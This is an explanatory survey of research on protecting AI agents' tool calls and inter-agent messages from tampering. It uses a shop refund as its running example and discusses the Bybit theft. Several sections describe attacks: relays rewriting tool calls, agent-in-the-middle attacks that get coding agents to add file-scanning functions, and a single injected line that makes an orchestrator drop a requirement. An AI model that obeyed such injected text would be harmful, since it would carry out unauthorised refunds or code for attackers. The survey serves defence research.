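The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves in these tests, without any provider taking part. The results show that the cryptography adds little overhead, but they don't cover the work a large provider would have to do to protect and replace its signing keys across many machines.

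### What the signature leaves out

Sign-c covers structured tool calls but not ordinary text. If the shop's agent answers customers in a chat window, a relay could replace the returns link in the answer without invalidating the signature. If the agent sends the same answer through an email tool, the signature covers the text because it is an argument of a tool call. For agents that run code the model writes in the body of its response, as CaMeL does, the canonical form would have to include that code.

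The scheme also assumes that the provider and the agent program are trustworthy. A dishonest provider could sign a call that its model never made, and a malicious plugin in the agent program could change the amount after the shim's check.

A signature doesn't stop a relay from copying passwords or customers' details either. To prevent that, Luo and colleagues add an optional layer of encryption between the shim and the signing gateway. The relay can still read the model's name and the other details it needs for routing, but not the conversation. A relay can't convert a message it can't read, so a shop that relies on format conversion couldn't use this layer.

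### A relay that its operator can't alter

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, from June 2026, describes AEGIS, a relay that requires no changes from providers, so a shop doesn't have to wait for its provider to start signing tool calls. AEGIS handles conversations inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system, and from the person who controls the machine. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider are handled outside the enclave.

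The shop needs evidence that the enclave is running the unmodified relay program. The hardware provides this through attestation. It hashes the program loaded into the enclave to produce a value called the measurement, then signs a statement containing that value. AEGIS uses attestation in the following steps.

For each new release of the relay:

1. The operator publishes the source code, the instructions for building it and the expected measurement. The operator signs this information and adds it to a public transparency log.
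2. The shop, or a coding agent working for it, reads the source code, checks the log entry and builds the program itself. If the build has the published measurement, the shop saves the measurement.

For each session:

3. A small program on the shop's computer, the sidecar, sends the enclave a nonce, which is a random number for one use only.
4. The enclave returns a hardware-signed statement with its measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection.
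5. The sidecar confirms that the hardware's signature is genuine, that debugging is off, and that all three values are correct. Only then does it send the request.

For each request:

6. The operator's software chooses a provider and an account by name. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list inside the measured program, so the operator can't substitute another address.
7. The enclave forwards the body of the request and the response unchanged, and gives the operator only usage data such as token counts.

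The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old statement, and the certificate hash stops it from showing a statement from an honest enclave while connecting the shop to a different program.

The sidecar completes all its checks before it sends anything. The closest comparable relay lets clients verify a signature only after they have sent their request, by which time a malicious program could already have read the request. AEGIS also protects each fragment of a streamed response as it arrives. An agent can therefore act safely on an early tool call without waiting for the response to finish, as it would have to with a signature over the complete response.

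### Test results for AEGIS

The program inside the enclave has 851 lines of code, so a person could read all of it. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the comparable relay has 10,434. The researchers planted ten faults in the program to test whether coding agents could review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. These results are encouraging, but finding planted faults in a small program is probably easier than finding one that a dishonest operator has carefully hidden.

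The researchers tried four attacks from Liu and colleagues: replacing a command, replacing a software package's name, making either change only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary relay, and none worked against AEGIS. A takeover like the one Obsidian Security demonstrated on LiteLLM would presumably give the attacker control of only the software outside the enclave, which never has the tool call in readable form.

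The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request. The same code added 3.7 milliseconds when it ran outside an enclave, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 milliseconds of the delay. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, which matters mainly for agents that send images or long documents. Opening each new session took another 12 milliseconds.

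Attestation establishes which program is running, but someone still has to judge whether that program is safe. AEGIS therefore depends on someone reading the enclave program's code at each release. It also depends on hardware without serious flaws, and researchers have broken other kinds of enclave. The operator can still observe the size and timing of messages. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* acknowledges that this can be enough to reconstruct some of the text, though it doesn't let the operator change a refund.

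The protection stops at the next company that decrypts the traffic, which is a more serious limit for the shop. The researchers tested AEGIS with OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, but OpenRouter is itself a relay. If OpenRouter or one of its suppliers changed a refund to $420.00, AEGIS would deliver the false amount unchanged. Every later relay would need its own enclave and attestation, which the prototype doesn't support. A sign-c signature, by contrast, remains valid through any number of relays.

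AEGIS also works only if the operator chooses to run it. A reseller who profits from tampering won't, but a shop can refuse to use relays that don't offer attestation.

### One connection run by two parties

*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent program and the relay act together as one client in a single TLS connection to the provider, without provider signatures or special hardware. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. The agent program supplies the prompt, the relay supplies its access key for the provider, and the provider receives an ordinary encrypted request.

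When the response arrives, the relay sends its share of the decryption key to the agent program. The agent program can then read the response and use TLS's integrity check to confirm that nobody has changed it. The relay never sees the text, so the agent program has to prove how many tokens it used. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else in the response.

TrustedARI requires a lot of computation and network traffic. The test queries averaged 543 bytes, and preparing each one took 1.32 seconds of computation and 42.65 megabytes of traffic between the agent program and the relay, or nearly 80,000 bytes of traffic for each byte of the query. Opening a connection took between 7 and 36 seconds, depending on the network, but the agent could then reuse it. Agents often resend a long conversation at every turn, so TrustedARI would probably be too slow for most of them.

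The security proof also assumes that the relay follows the protocol, though it may try to learn secrets or overcharge. This assumption is hard to justify for relays like the nine that Liu and colleagues found rewriting tool calls.

| | sign-c | AEGIS | TrustedARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it, besides the user | The provider | The relay operator | The relay operator |
| What the user has to trust | The provider, and the source of its public key | The hardware, and a reading of 851 lines of code | That the relay follows the protocol |
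| Can the relay read the conversation? | Yes, without the optional encryption | No | No |
| Protection through a chain of relays | Yes | Only if every relay is attested | Only as far as the next company that decrypts |
| Typical delay per request | 3 milliseconds | 6 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds, plus network time |

### From the agent program to the tool server

After the shim has accepted the refund call, the agent program sends it to the tool server, perhaps through another gateway. This part of the path needs a signature of its own. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, turn each tool request into a signed manifest with three parts:

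```
M = (M_u, M_m, τ)
```

*M_u* contains what the user may see, such as the request number and the type of task. *M_m* contains the name of the tool, its arguments and the permissions for this request. τ (tau) is the time of the request and how long it remains valid. A signing service checks the manifest against the company's rules, puts it into canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash. The private key stays in a separate security device. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs and adds the manifest to an append-only log.

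In Jamshidi and colleagues' example, a manifest is valid for 300 seconds. If the tool server checked only the timestamp, an attacker could resend the same $42.00 refund within those five minutes, so the server also has to store the request numbers it has handled, at least until they expire.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributed. The complete system accepted 0.8% of invalid manifests, compared with 18.7% without signatures. Without the time check, it detected 22.8% of replays instead of 99.1%. These figures deserve little weight because the manifests were synthetic and the published list of test settings still contains placeholders such as "specify actual value". Verification also succeeded only about 80% of the time at every workload, partly because news of withdrawn keys spread slowly, and a shop couldn't operate with about 20% of its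 refunds failing.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, the Secure Model Context Protocol. A central registry gives every user, agent and tool server an identity and a credential, and the agent and the tool server verify each other's credentials before they exchange calls. Each call includes the caller's identity, the chain of people and agents who authorised it, a risk level, a timestamp and a nonce. The tool server or its gateway also signs the result, so an agent program could detect if it was changed on its way back, for example from "refund refused" to "refund complete". Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and a list of the threats it addresses, which is weaker evidence than a test.

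An existing web standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421, published in 2024), lets the sender of a request sign chosen parts of it, such as the address and certain headers. To protect the body, the sender puts a hash of it in a header and signs that header too. The signature can also include a time and a nonce.

Signing would suit MCP requests well. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives a sample request for the July revision whose headers contain the method, the tool name and an access token. The token shows that the sender may use the server, but it doesn't depend on the contents of the request, so a gateway can change a value from 4200 to 42000 without invalidating the token. A signature over the headers and a hash of the body would reveal that change. It would also reveal a change to the tool name in both the header and the body, which MCP's own comparison of the two wouldn't detect.

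Luo and colleagues consider the standard unsuitable for the path from the provider to the agent program, because relays there rewrite the body and can remove the signature. A gateway in front of a tool server usually has less reason to rewrite the body, but the tool server would still have to reject unsigned requests.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes sessions from the protocol's web transport, according to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026). This makes replay protection harder for signing schemes like sign-c, which use the session and turn to recognise an old message. To work with MCP, such a scheme would have to create its own session numbers or give each call a separate nonce.

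### Where verification ends

A signature protects the refund only as far as the last program that checks it:

| Part of the path | Who signs | Who checks | A change that the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to agent program | The provider | The shim | A plugin raises the amount after the shim's check |
| Agent program to tool server | The agent program | The tool server | The server verifies $42.00, then requests $420.00 |
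| Tool server to e-commerce platform | Usually nobody | The platform checks only an access key | A gateway in front of the platform changes the amount |

To protect the whole path, the payment processor would need to check the provider's signature itself. It would need the original tool call, the provider's public key and a way to match "order 1042" with its own number for the payment. AP2's mandates carry signed purchase details to the processor, but they don't cover refunds.

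The protection can end earlier if signed calls also have to work with older software. A separate specification, also called *SMCP*, adds signatures around ordinary MCP messages. A tool server that doesn't support it processes the call as a normal MCP request. This makes the specification easy to introduce, but the shop gains nothing from signing its calls if the refund server never checks the signatures.

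Where a call is signed also matters. The add-on *xat-langchain* signs each web request that an agent's tools send to outside services, so if a tool has already changed the refund to $420.00, the false amount would get a valid signature. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* puts messages in an envelope with a nonce, a timestamp and a shared-key authentication code. Any program that can check the code could also forge it, because both tasks use the same key. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) signs only tool definitions, so it can reveal a changed description but not a changed refund.

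### Adoption by the end of 2026

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that no provider cryptographically protected tool calls between the model and the client. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key*, published at the end of March 2026, had reported that OpenAI signed none of its responses, and that Anthropic signed the blocks containing a model's extended reasoning but not its text or tool calls. If so, Anthropic already has much of what it would need to sign tool calls.

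No major provider appears to have begun signing tool calls since then. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which its author rewrote in October using the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, still describes signed responses as something providers don't yet offer.

Signing tool calls could require only a small change. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider add one header to each response, containing a signature over *H*(κ(*c*)), and publish its key on its website. Clients that don't check signatures would ignore the header. As described, this shorter signature doesn't cover the session, the turn or the request, so a relay could replay an old refund. The signed response that Liu and colleagues propose prevents this with a nonce that the client chooses. It also includes the model's name, which would reveal a switch to a cheaper model.

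A single provider could start signing tool calls without waiting for the others, because the signature involves only that provider and the customers who check it. Relays would not have to change anything if they passed the signature on.

MCP doesn't require signed calls either. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard submitted in March, would sign every MCP message and tool definition and protect against replay. Sharif revised it in August, but it is still only a proposal. The MCP project's own recent proposals include extensions for events, long-running tasks and skills. The project says it now plans to publish new versions of the specification each March and September, so the next regular opportunity to add signatures is March 2027.

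A shop that doesn't need a relay can already get most of the benefit of sign-c by connecting directly to its provider. TLS then protects the refund call from the provider's servers to the agent program. The shop gives up the relay's cost savings and automatic switching between providers, and the path from the agent program to the payment processor remains as exposed as before.

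## What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature, whether from the shop's agent program or from a provider using sign-c, shows which key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since. It doesn't show that the refund is right. An error can still arise in any of these places:

| Where the error arises | Refund example | Why the signature is still valid |
|---|---|---|
| In the content, before signing | A false line in an email makes the agent drop the refund limit | The key signs the wrong content |
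| On the signer's screen | A supervisor sees $42.00 but signs $420.00 | The supervisor's key did sign $420.00 |
| After verification | The recipient verifies $42.00, then refunds $420.00 | Nobody changed the signed message |

### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop uses several agents to handle the refund. One reads the complaint, another checks the returns policy and a third writes the refund call. Each agent's output becomes another's input, so a program that forwards their messages can mislead one agent by altering what the previous one wrote. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) treats this as a security problem in its own right.

 

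*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically have no cryptographic authentication.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack called agent-in-the-middle. A language model controlled by the attacker reads every message sent to one victim agent and replaces it with new instructions, which it adjusts as the conversation develops. The attacker can't change the agents or any other messages.

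In one test, the attacker tried to make groups of GPT-4o agents that were writing code add a function that scans a user's files. The attack succeeded in 73.1% to 98.5% of tasks, depending on the software and on how the agents were connected. Changing the answers to multiple-choice science questions was harder, with success rates as low as 40.7%, probably because the other agents notice a wrong answer more readily than an extra function.

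He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents write software together. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of tasks, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of tasks through the two agents involved in coding. He and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of the work.

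One study found that a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, was generally the easiest arrangement to attack. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack and got a different pattern. On science questions, with agents built in the AutoGen framework, it succeeded 20.1% of the time against a chain and 83.7% when every agent could talk to every other. With the CAMEL framework, it succeeded 89.8% of the time against a chain and 26.6% when all the agents could talk to each other. The two studies used different models and versions of the attack, but together they suggest that a shop can't protect its agents just by choosing how to connect them.

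### Majority votes without keys

MIRROR protects messages between agents without using signatures. The sending agent writes one message, and its software puts the message into canonical form, hashes it and transmits over several routes, such as different gateways. With five routes, three carry the message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if the same hash arrives on at least three routes and one of them also delivers a message that matches it.

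A gateway that changes $42.00 to $420.00 can also replace the hash, so the protection comes entirely from the vote among the five routes. If an attacker controls two routes, the other three still deliver the hash of the $42.00 message, but with control of three, the attacker can get the receiver to accept $420.00.

The routes therefore have to be independent. Lun and colleagues advise that no single provider, region or administrator should carry a majority of them. Splitting five routes two, two and one among three companies protects against the takeover of any one company, which running all five through one company would not. Independence is hard to check when the gateways' own suppliers are hidden. If three of the shop's gateways bought their service from the same aggregator, that aggregator could decide every vote.

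In Lun and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded whenever it controlled more than half the routes and never when it controlled fewer. They acknowledge that this follows from the design. All the routes shared one underlying service, so the tests don't show whether a company could find five independent routes in practice.

MIRROR used no extra model tokens. A language model that judged each message used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system and, in another test, blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. But Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever the keys are already in place, because a signature can reveal tampering on a single route.

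The shop couldn't get the same protection by asking a model the same question through five relays, because the model might give five different answers. The provider would have to generate one answer and send it through all five relays, which would require its cooperation, as signing does. Neither method helps if the message was already wrong when the provider sent it.

### Signed lists of requirements

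Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested what signing adds when several agents share a task. In their system, an orchestrator is the only agent that reads the user's request. Two workers each propose part of the decision, and a merger combines their proposals. The system works as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word and writes a rule for it that a program can check.
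2. Ordinary code removes any item whose quotation isn't in the request or whose rule isn't valid. It then signs the list.
3. Before the workers start, code checks the signature. If the check fails, the system stops.
4. Code tests the merger's decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If it fails again, the system refuses to act.

For the shop, an item on the list might look like this:

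```json
{"source_quote": "The refund must not exceed 4200 cents.",
 "predicate": {"op": "le", "variable": "refund_cents",
               "value": 4200}}
```

Here "le" means "less than or equal to". If an intermediary changes both limits to 42000, the signature check fails.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 48 invented tasks about computer access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each task had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, and preferences that pushed the agents toward breaking a requirement. Chen and colleagues ran each task with every combination of six ways of passing on the requirements and five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an unsafe commit, in which the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

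| Condition | Structured message, no checks | Unsigned list with checks | Signed list with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| An intermediary shortens the message | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| An intermediary alters a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A false tool result reaches a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A false tool result reaches the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

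Across the three attacks, signed lists of requirements reduced unsafe commits from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signature itself made a difference only when an intermediary altered a requirement, because with an unsigned list the code checked the decision against the altered version. In the other conditions, unsigned lists did equally well because the improvement came from checking the decision.

A valid signature on arrival doesn't prove that the recipient followed the signed list. In the two attacks with false tool results, the worker or merger had a genuine list but also received text telling it to ignore a requirement. Only a check on the final decision could show whether it had obeyed the list.

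The design guaranteed the 0% figure, since the attacker had no key. None of those runs finished the work. The system refused to act in 97.9% of them, and the remaining 2.1% failed for other reasons. As with sign-c, an attacker could still block the work.

Even without an attack, the signed list didn't help Qwen3-8B make more correct decisions. The system completed 43.8% of tasks correctly with either the signed list or the structured message. The list mainly turned bad decisions into refusals.

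Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. When an intermediary altered a requirement, signed lists again prevented every unsafe commit, while structured messages had unsafe commit rates of 83.3% and 100%, respectively. Without an attack, signed lists did slightly worse than structured messages, with rates of 11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b, because the orchestrator sometimes wrote a wrong rule and the code enforced it.

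The runs used a shared-key authentication code, not a digital signature. Chen and colleagues later replaced the codes with digital signatures in 832 recorded checks, and each check gave the same result as before.

### One false line before signing

The signed list can only be as good as the orchestrator's reading of the request. To test this, Chen and colleagues added one adversarial line to the text the orchestrator read. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

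| Model | Unsafe commits, no attack | With the added line | With the added line and pre-signing checks | Harmless requests refused by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

In every unsafe commit after the attacker's added line, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Checking the quotations didn't prevent this, because the line was part of the text and the orchestrator could quote it accurately. In the shop, a customer's email might end with a sentence saying that the refund limit no longer applies. If the orchestrator therefore leaves the limit off the list, the code signs the list without it, and a $420.00 refund passes every later check.

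This is prompt injection. It exposes the same gap that Louck et al. and Aviv et al. found in AP2, where a valid mandate can record a purchase the user never wanted.

Chen and colleagues proposed eight rules for checking a list before signing it, and tested six of them on the recorded runs. The most useful rule checks for completeness. It finds each sentence in the request that contains a word such as "must", "only" or "never", and blocks signing unless a valid item on the list covers that sentence. All 76 unsafe commits that the checks prevented had failed this one. Labelling text as coming from the user or from elsewhere did not change the results.

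Some refusals of harmless requests were useful. The checks refused 22 such requests with Qwen3-8B. Without the checks, seven would have led to unsafe commits, 11 would have failed or ended in a refusal, and only four would have succeeded. The share of harmless tasks completed correctly fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b, and didn't change for gemma-4-12b.

The checks' perfect record against the added line is a best-case result, because Chen and colleagues designed the checks after seeing the attacks and took some of the words the checks look for from the attack texts. An attacker might get through by using different wording, or by persuading the orchestrator to quote the correct sentence but write a looser rule beside it.

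The tasks were also much simpler than most business requests, and the three models are small. A 12-task trial with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, gave a similar result: unsafe commits rose from 8.3% to 75.0% after the added line. Chen and colleagues didn't test any flagship model, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents. The underlying problem still applies to them, because a signature can't correct a list that was already wrong when it was signed.

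One of the two untested rules would have a person confirm any requirement that authorises an irreversible action. Confirmation helps only if the person sees what will be signed with the key.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The people who approved the transaction were in the same position as a supervisor approving an agent's refund, although no AI agent was involved.

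Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. The signers used a website run by Safe, a company that provides such wallets. According to Safe's investigation, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop and took over the developer's cloud sessions. They then altered a script the website sent to its users' browsers.

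Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened from the altered script:

1. The website worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
2. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the script sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature.
3. After the signer had signed, the script put the details of the routine transfer back beside the new signature, so the next signer would also see a routine transfer.
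4. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the other transaction. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with their own, and they emptied the wallet.

Each signature was valid for the transaction that the signer's wallet had received, but the website showed a different transaction. So the attackers didn't need to forge a signature or steal a signing key.

Early accounts differ on whose computers the attackers had compromised. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, attributed it to malware on the signers' devices but noted that parts of its account were inferences. Two days later, Bybit (2025) announced that two outside security firms had found no sign of a compromise in its systems. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025)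 reports that one of the firms, Sygnia, had traced the malicious code to Safe's cloud storage. The forensic findings are the better evidence, and they mean that the signers' laptops would have displayed the false transaction even if they had been perfectly secure.

The attackers removed the altered script two minutes after the theft, so anyone who inspected the website later would have found nothing wrong. A review of Safe's source code wouldn't have helped either. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation reports that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the code or in the programs that control the wallets.

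The signers had another chance to notice, because a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a private key, has its own screen. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device. But Rivas and colleagues explain that those details would have been hard to understand. Some devices can't display this kind of transaction in readable form, and others show its fields but not what the code inside them will do. One field revealed an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type a month earlier.

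In the Bybit theft, as in the earlier one from Radiant Capital, the screen showed a legitimate transaction while the hardware wallet received a malicious one, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

### Showing the approver what the key will sign

A component that the attacker can't reach has to build the approver's display from the exact data that the key will sign. Bybit's signers had two displays. They could read the transaction on a website, but the attackers controlled it. The hardware wallet had the real data but couldn't show clearly what it meant.

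Trail of Bits recommends a second check, in which a program on a separate computer calculates the hash of the intended transaction and the signer compares it, character by character, with the hash on the hardware wallet. This would have exposed the substitution at Bybit, but it depends on signers doing a tedious comparison every time. Rivas and colleagues consider it highly likely that signers will approve data they haven't read.

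They suggest making the transaction easier to read. Bybit mostly needed to make simple transfers, so it could have used a wallet that allowed nothing else and displayed each transfer in plain language. They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against the company's rules. To block a transaction, that service would probably need to hold one of the required keys, because Bybit's wallet accepted a fully signed transaction from anyone.

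A refund is easier to display than a cryptocurrency transaction because it needs only an amount, a currency, an order and a card. The shop could give its supervisor a separate device with its own private key. The device would receive the exact request, show all four details and refuse to sign any request containing something it couldn't display. A gateway between the refund tool and the payment processor would then check the supervisor's signature against the request it was about to send.

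If the agent program sent the device a request for 42000 cents, the supervisor would see $420.00. If it sent the device a request for 4200 cents and the refund tool later asked for 42000, the gateway would reject the request. The supervisor would still need to know that the kettle cost $42.00, and should get that price from the shop's order records, not through the agent program.

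## Downstream effects, read-back and reconciliation

If a tampered action gets past every earlier check, the shop can still find it by comparing what the agent decided with what the destination recorded. It has to do this quickly, because other systems soon act on the false result.

Suppose the payment processor correctly refunds $42.00 for the kettle, but the database tool records the refund as $420.00. Other systems then read that row:

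| System | What it does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts program | Records a $420.00 payment to the customer | The books show $378.00 less cash than the shop has |
| Notice program | Emails the customer that $420.00 is on its way | The customer asks for the missing $378.00 |
| Fraud program | Counts a refund of ten times the kettle's price | The customer's risk score rises, and the shop may refuse later claims |
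| Another support agent | Compares the $420.00 in the row with the $42.00 on the customer's bank statement | The agent refunds another $378.00 |

The second refund turns a false record into a real loss if the payment has that much left to refund. The support agent might check the accounts and the email first and find that both match the row. But both took their figure from the row, so the match doesn't show that the figure is right. If an engineer later corrects the row, the other records stay wrong until someone corrects them too.

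### How a false output spreads among finance agents

In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false output spreads through a team of AI agents. They built a simulated finance company with seven specialist agents, whose jobs included risk assessment, fraud detection and customer service. A money transfer went through policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks before a decision step approved or rejected it. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model.

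The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting database, once normally and once with an alteration. Each agent's harm score measures how much its output differed between the two runs, and is the average of one rule-based score and two scores from AI judges. Local harm is the sum of the scores for the targeted agents, and global harm is the sum for all participating agents.

```
harm amplification = global harm / local harm
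```

They tested 12 scenarios, with 50 altered requests in each. The table gives the averages with no defence in place:

| What the researchers altered | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 58.0% |
| Several agents, so that their errors supported each other | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 68.7% |
| Information that several agents shared | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 70.7% |
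| Several agents, with a delayed trigger | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 60.4% |

When Rahman and colleagues altered one agent, the others accounted for about three quarters of the total harm. The most successful attack, lowering a risk rating, succeeded in 88% of requests, compared with 42% for changing a transfer's destination account. They explain that later agents treat a risk rating as evidence for their own decisions.

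The amplification ratio tends to fall as the number of targets rises, because if an attacker altered every agent, local and global harm would be equal and the ratio would be 1. The score counts differences in wording, and a language model may word the same answer differently in two runs. An attack counted as successful if the alteration took place, nothing blocked it and the system completed the task, so the 58.0% success rate isn't the share of requests that lost money.

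The researchers also compared four defences. The ranges below cover the four kinds of alteration:

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0–70.7% | 97.3–100% |
| Repeated warnings in the agents' prompts | 56.7–68.8% | 98.0–100% |
| LlamaFirewall-style check of each proposed tool call | 32.7–50.0% | 69.6–80.0% |
| ToolSafe-style check of each step | 46.7–68.0% | 91.2–96.0% |
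| IntegrityGuard | 4.7–25.3% | 60.0–88.1% |

IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, uses a language model to compare each agent's task, tool results and final output. It blocks an output that concerns the wrong account, contradicts the tool results or follows a planted instruction. It was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced global harm only from 0.87 to 0.82 when the researchers altered a single agent. It also blocked about a third of the harmless requests in that test and raised token use by 80%.

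The study didn't cover malicious tools or attacks on the network. IntegrityGuard would probably miss a false result from a tool server, because the agent's output would agree with it. The shop needs evidence from outside the tool to catch that.

### Read-back

Read-back means checking what the destination recorded without going through the tool that performed the action. The tool's success message isn't evidence, because a tool that alters the action can also fake the message.

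For the kettle refund, the shop could run a separate checking program with its own key to the payment processor. The key would let the program read refunds but not create them. The program would connect directly to the processor, find the payment for order 1042 and compare the fields:

| Field | Agent's decision | Processor's record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Order 1042 | Order 1042 | Yes |
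| Number of refunds | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Amount in cents | 4200 | 42000 | No |
| Currency | USD | USD | Yes |
| Payee | Original card | Original card | Yes |

A program that checks only whether a refund exists will miss a wrong amount. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) makes the same point about invoices, where a row may exist without the right amount. The paper's software checks an action's effect whenever the tool's response is unclear, for example after a lost connection. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the software repeats the action only if the result is false. The "unknown" result is necessary because a correct record may take a while to appear.

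Mansoor and colleagues designed this for trustworthy tools on unreliable networks, so their software accepts a clear report of success without checking it. To detect tampering, the shop has to read back every refund, especially those the tool reports as successful.

The checking program must also find the record itself. If it relied on the refund tool for the reference number, the tool could return the number of a different, correct $42.00 refund. *StateAct* (2026) applies this principle to agents that operate a computer. Its final check receives the original task and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of what it did. The check also rejects evidence from side files the agent created and looks instead for the file or database named in the task.

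Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested read-back on GitHub in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026). After each change to an issue, their program fetched the issue again and compared its title, text, status, labels and assignees. It detected a wrong title in all 40 runs that had one and accepted all 40 correct results. In another 40 runs, read-back was unavailable, and the program blocked the next task each time. Read-back revealed only the current state, so it couldn't show who had changed the title.

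Some services offer no way to look up whether an action took effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, explain that an agent using such a service has no safe choice after a lost connection. Repeating the action may perform it twice, assuming it succeeded may leave it undone, and reversing it may undo something that never happened. Repeating is safe only with an idempotency key or a similar safeguard.

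Read-back can also miss effects outside the record it checks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid while a database trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice confirms the payment status but doesn't show the notification. Similarly, a refund tool could refund order 1042 correctly and also send money to a thief who had bought something else.

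### Reconciliation

Reconciliation finds such extras by comparing the full list of decisions, *D*, with the full list of effects, *E*. The shop gives each refund an identifier that appears in both lists, such as the order and payment numbers. The comparison then gives three kinds of error:

```
missing effects   = entries in D with no partner in E
extra effects     = entries in E with no partner in D
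mismatched fields = partners whose details differ
```

Each entry can match only one other entry, so if the agent decided on one $42.00 refund and the processor made eleven, ten of them are extra.

Suppose the agent decides on 1,000 refunds in a day, worth $50,000.00 in total. The processor's list for the same day contains one error of each kind:

| Order | Agent's decision | Processor's record | Result |
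|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | $42.00 | $420.00 | Mismatched amount |
| 1187 | $60.00 | None | Missing effect |
| 1530 | None | $60.00 | Extra effect |
| 998 other orders | $49,898.00 | $49,898.00 | Every refund matches |
| Total | 1,000 refunds, $50,000.00 | 1,000 refunds, $50,378.00 | $378.00 too much |

Both lists contain the same number of refunds because the missing refund and the extra one cancel out. Their amounts cancel out too, so the $378.00 difference comes entirely from order 1042. An accountant who compared only the totals might trace the difference to that order, correct it and find that both lists total $50,000.00. The customer with order 1187 would still have no refund, and the customer with order 1530 would keep $60.00 that the agent never approved.

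The shop should get *E* directly from the processor. *D* is harder to get right, because the agent program's list, like its log, already includes any change a relay made. To catch those changes, the shop needs the model provider's signature or the provider's record of what the model produced.

Timing can also produce false errors. If a refund is issued just before midnight, the processor may record it under the next day's date, so the shop has to carry unmatched entries over to the next day's check before treating them as missing.

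### Comparing before the effect becomes final

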